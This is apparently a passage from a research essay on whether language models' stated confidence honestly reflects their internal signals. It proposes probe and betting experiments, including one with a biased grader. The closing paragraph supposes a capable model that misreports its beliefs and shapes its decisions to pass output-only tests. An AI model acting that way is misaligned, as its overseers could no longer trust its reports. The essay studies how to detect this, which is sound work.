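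The evidence therefore favours a learned mapping in mathematics, where outsiders predict a model's success as accurately as predictions based on the model's own activity. On factual questions, the model's activity gives a modest advantage, so an honest report could contain something that an outsider can't work out. Neither result settles whether confidence training makes a model use its private information. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* also leaves that question open, as well as whether such training would damage the internal signal.

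A learned mapping can be honest. A doctor who says "I'm right about 70% of the time with this kind of rash" is giving an honest estimate if they know nothing more about the case. The same statement is misleading if they have noticed something that makes them almost certain of the diagnosis. The two accounts therefore make different predictions mainly on questions where a model's internal signal differs from its track record on similar questions.

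Researchers could select such questions and measure the signal before and after training with a proper reward. If training produces honest reports, the model's stated confidence should start to follow the signal across individual questions of the same type and difficulty. Changing the signal while keeping the question and answer fixed should then change the stated confidence, along with the model's bets and abstentions. If only the stated confidence changes, training has probably taught the model a separate way of producing confidence statements.

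A developer could also test this by training a model with the biased grader that passes 10% of wrong answers, then offering it bets that a reliable source will settle. If the model states 27% but bets as if the chance were 20%, it has kept its belief about the truth separate from its prediction of the grader's verdict. If it also bets at 27%, training may have changed the belief itself, or the model may be applying the same learned number to both tasks.

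Tests based only on a model's outputs can't fully show whether it reports its beliefs honestly. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both of their conditions exactly when its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational agent who believes the stated numbers. A sufficiently capable model that misreported its beliefs and adjusted its decisions to fit the false report would also meet them.
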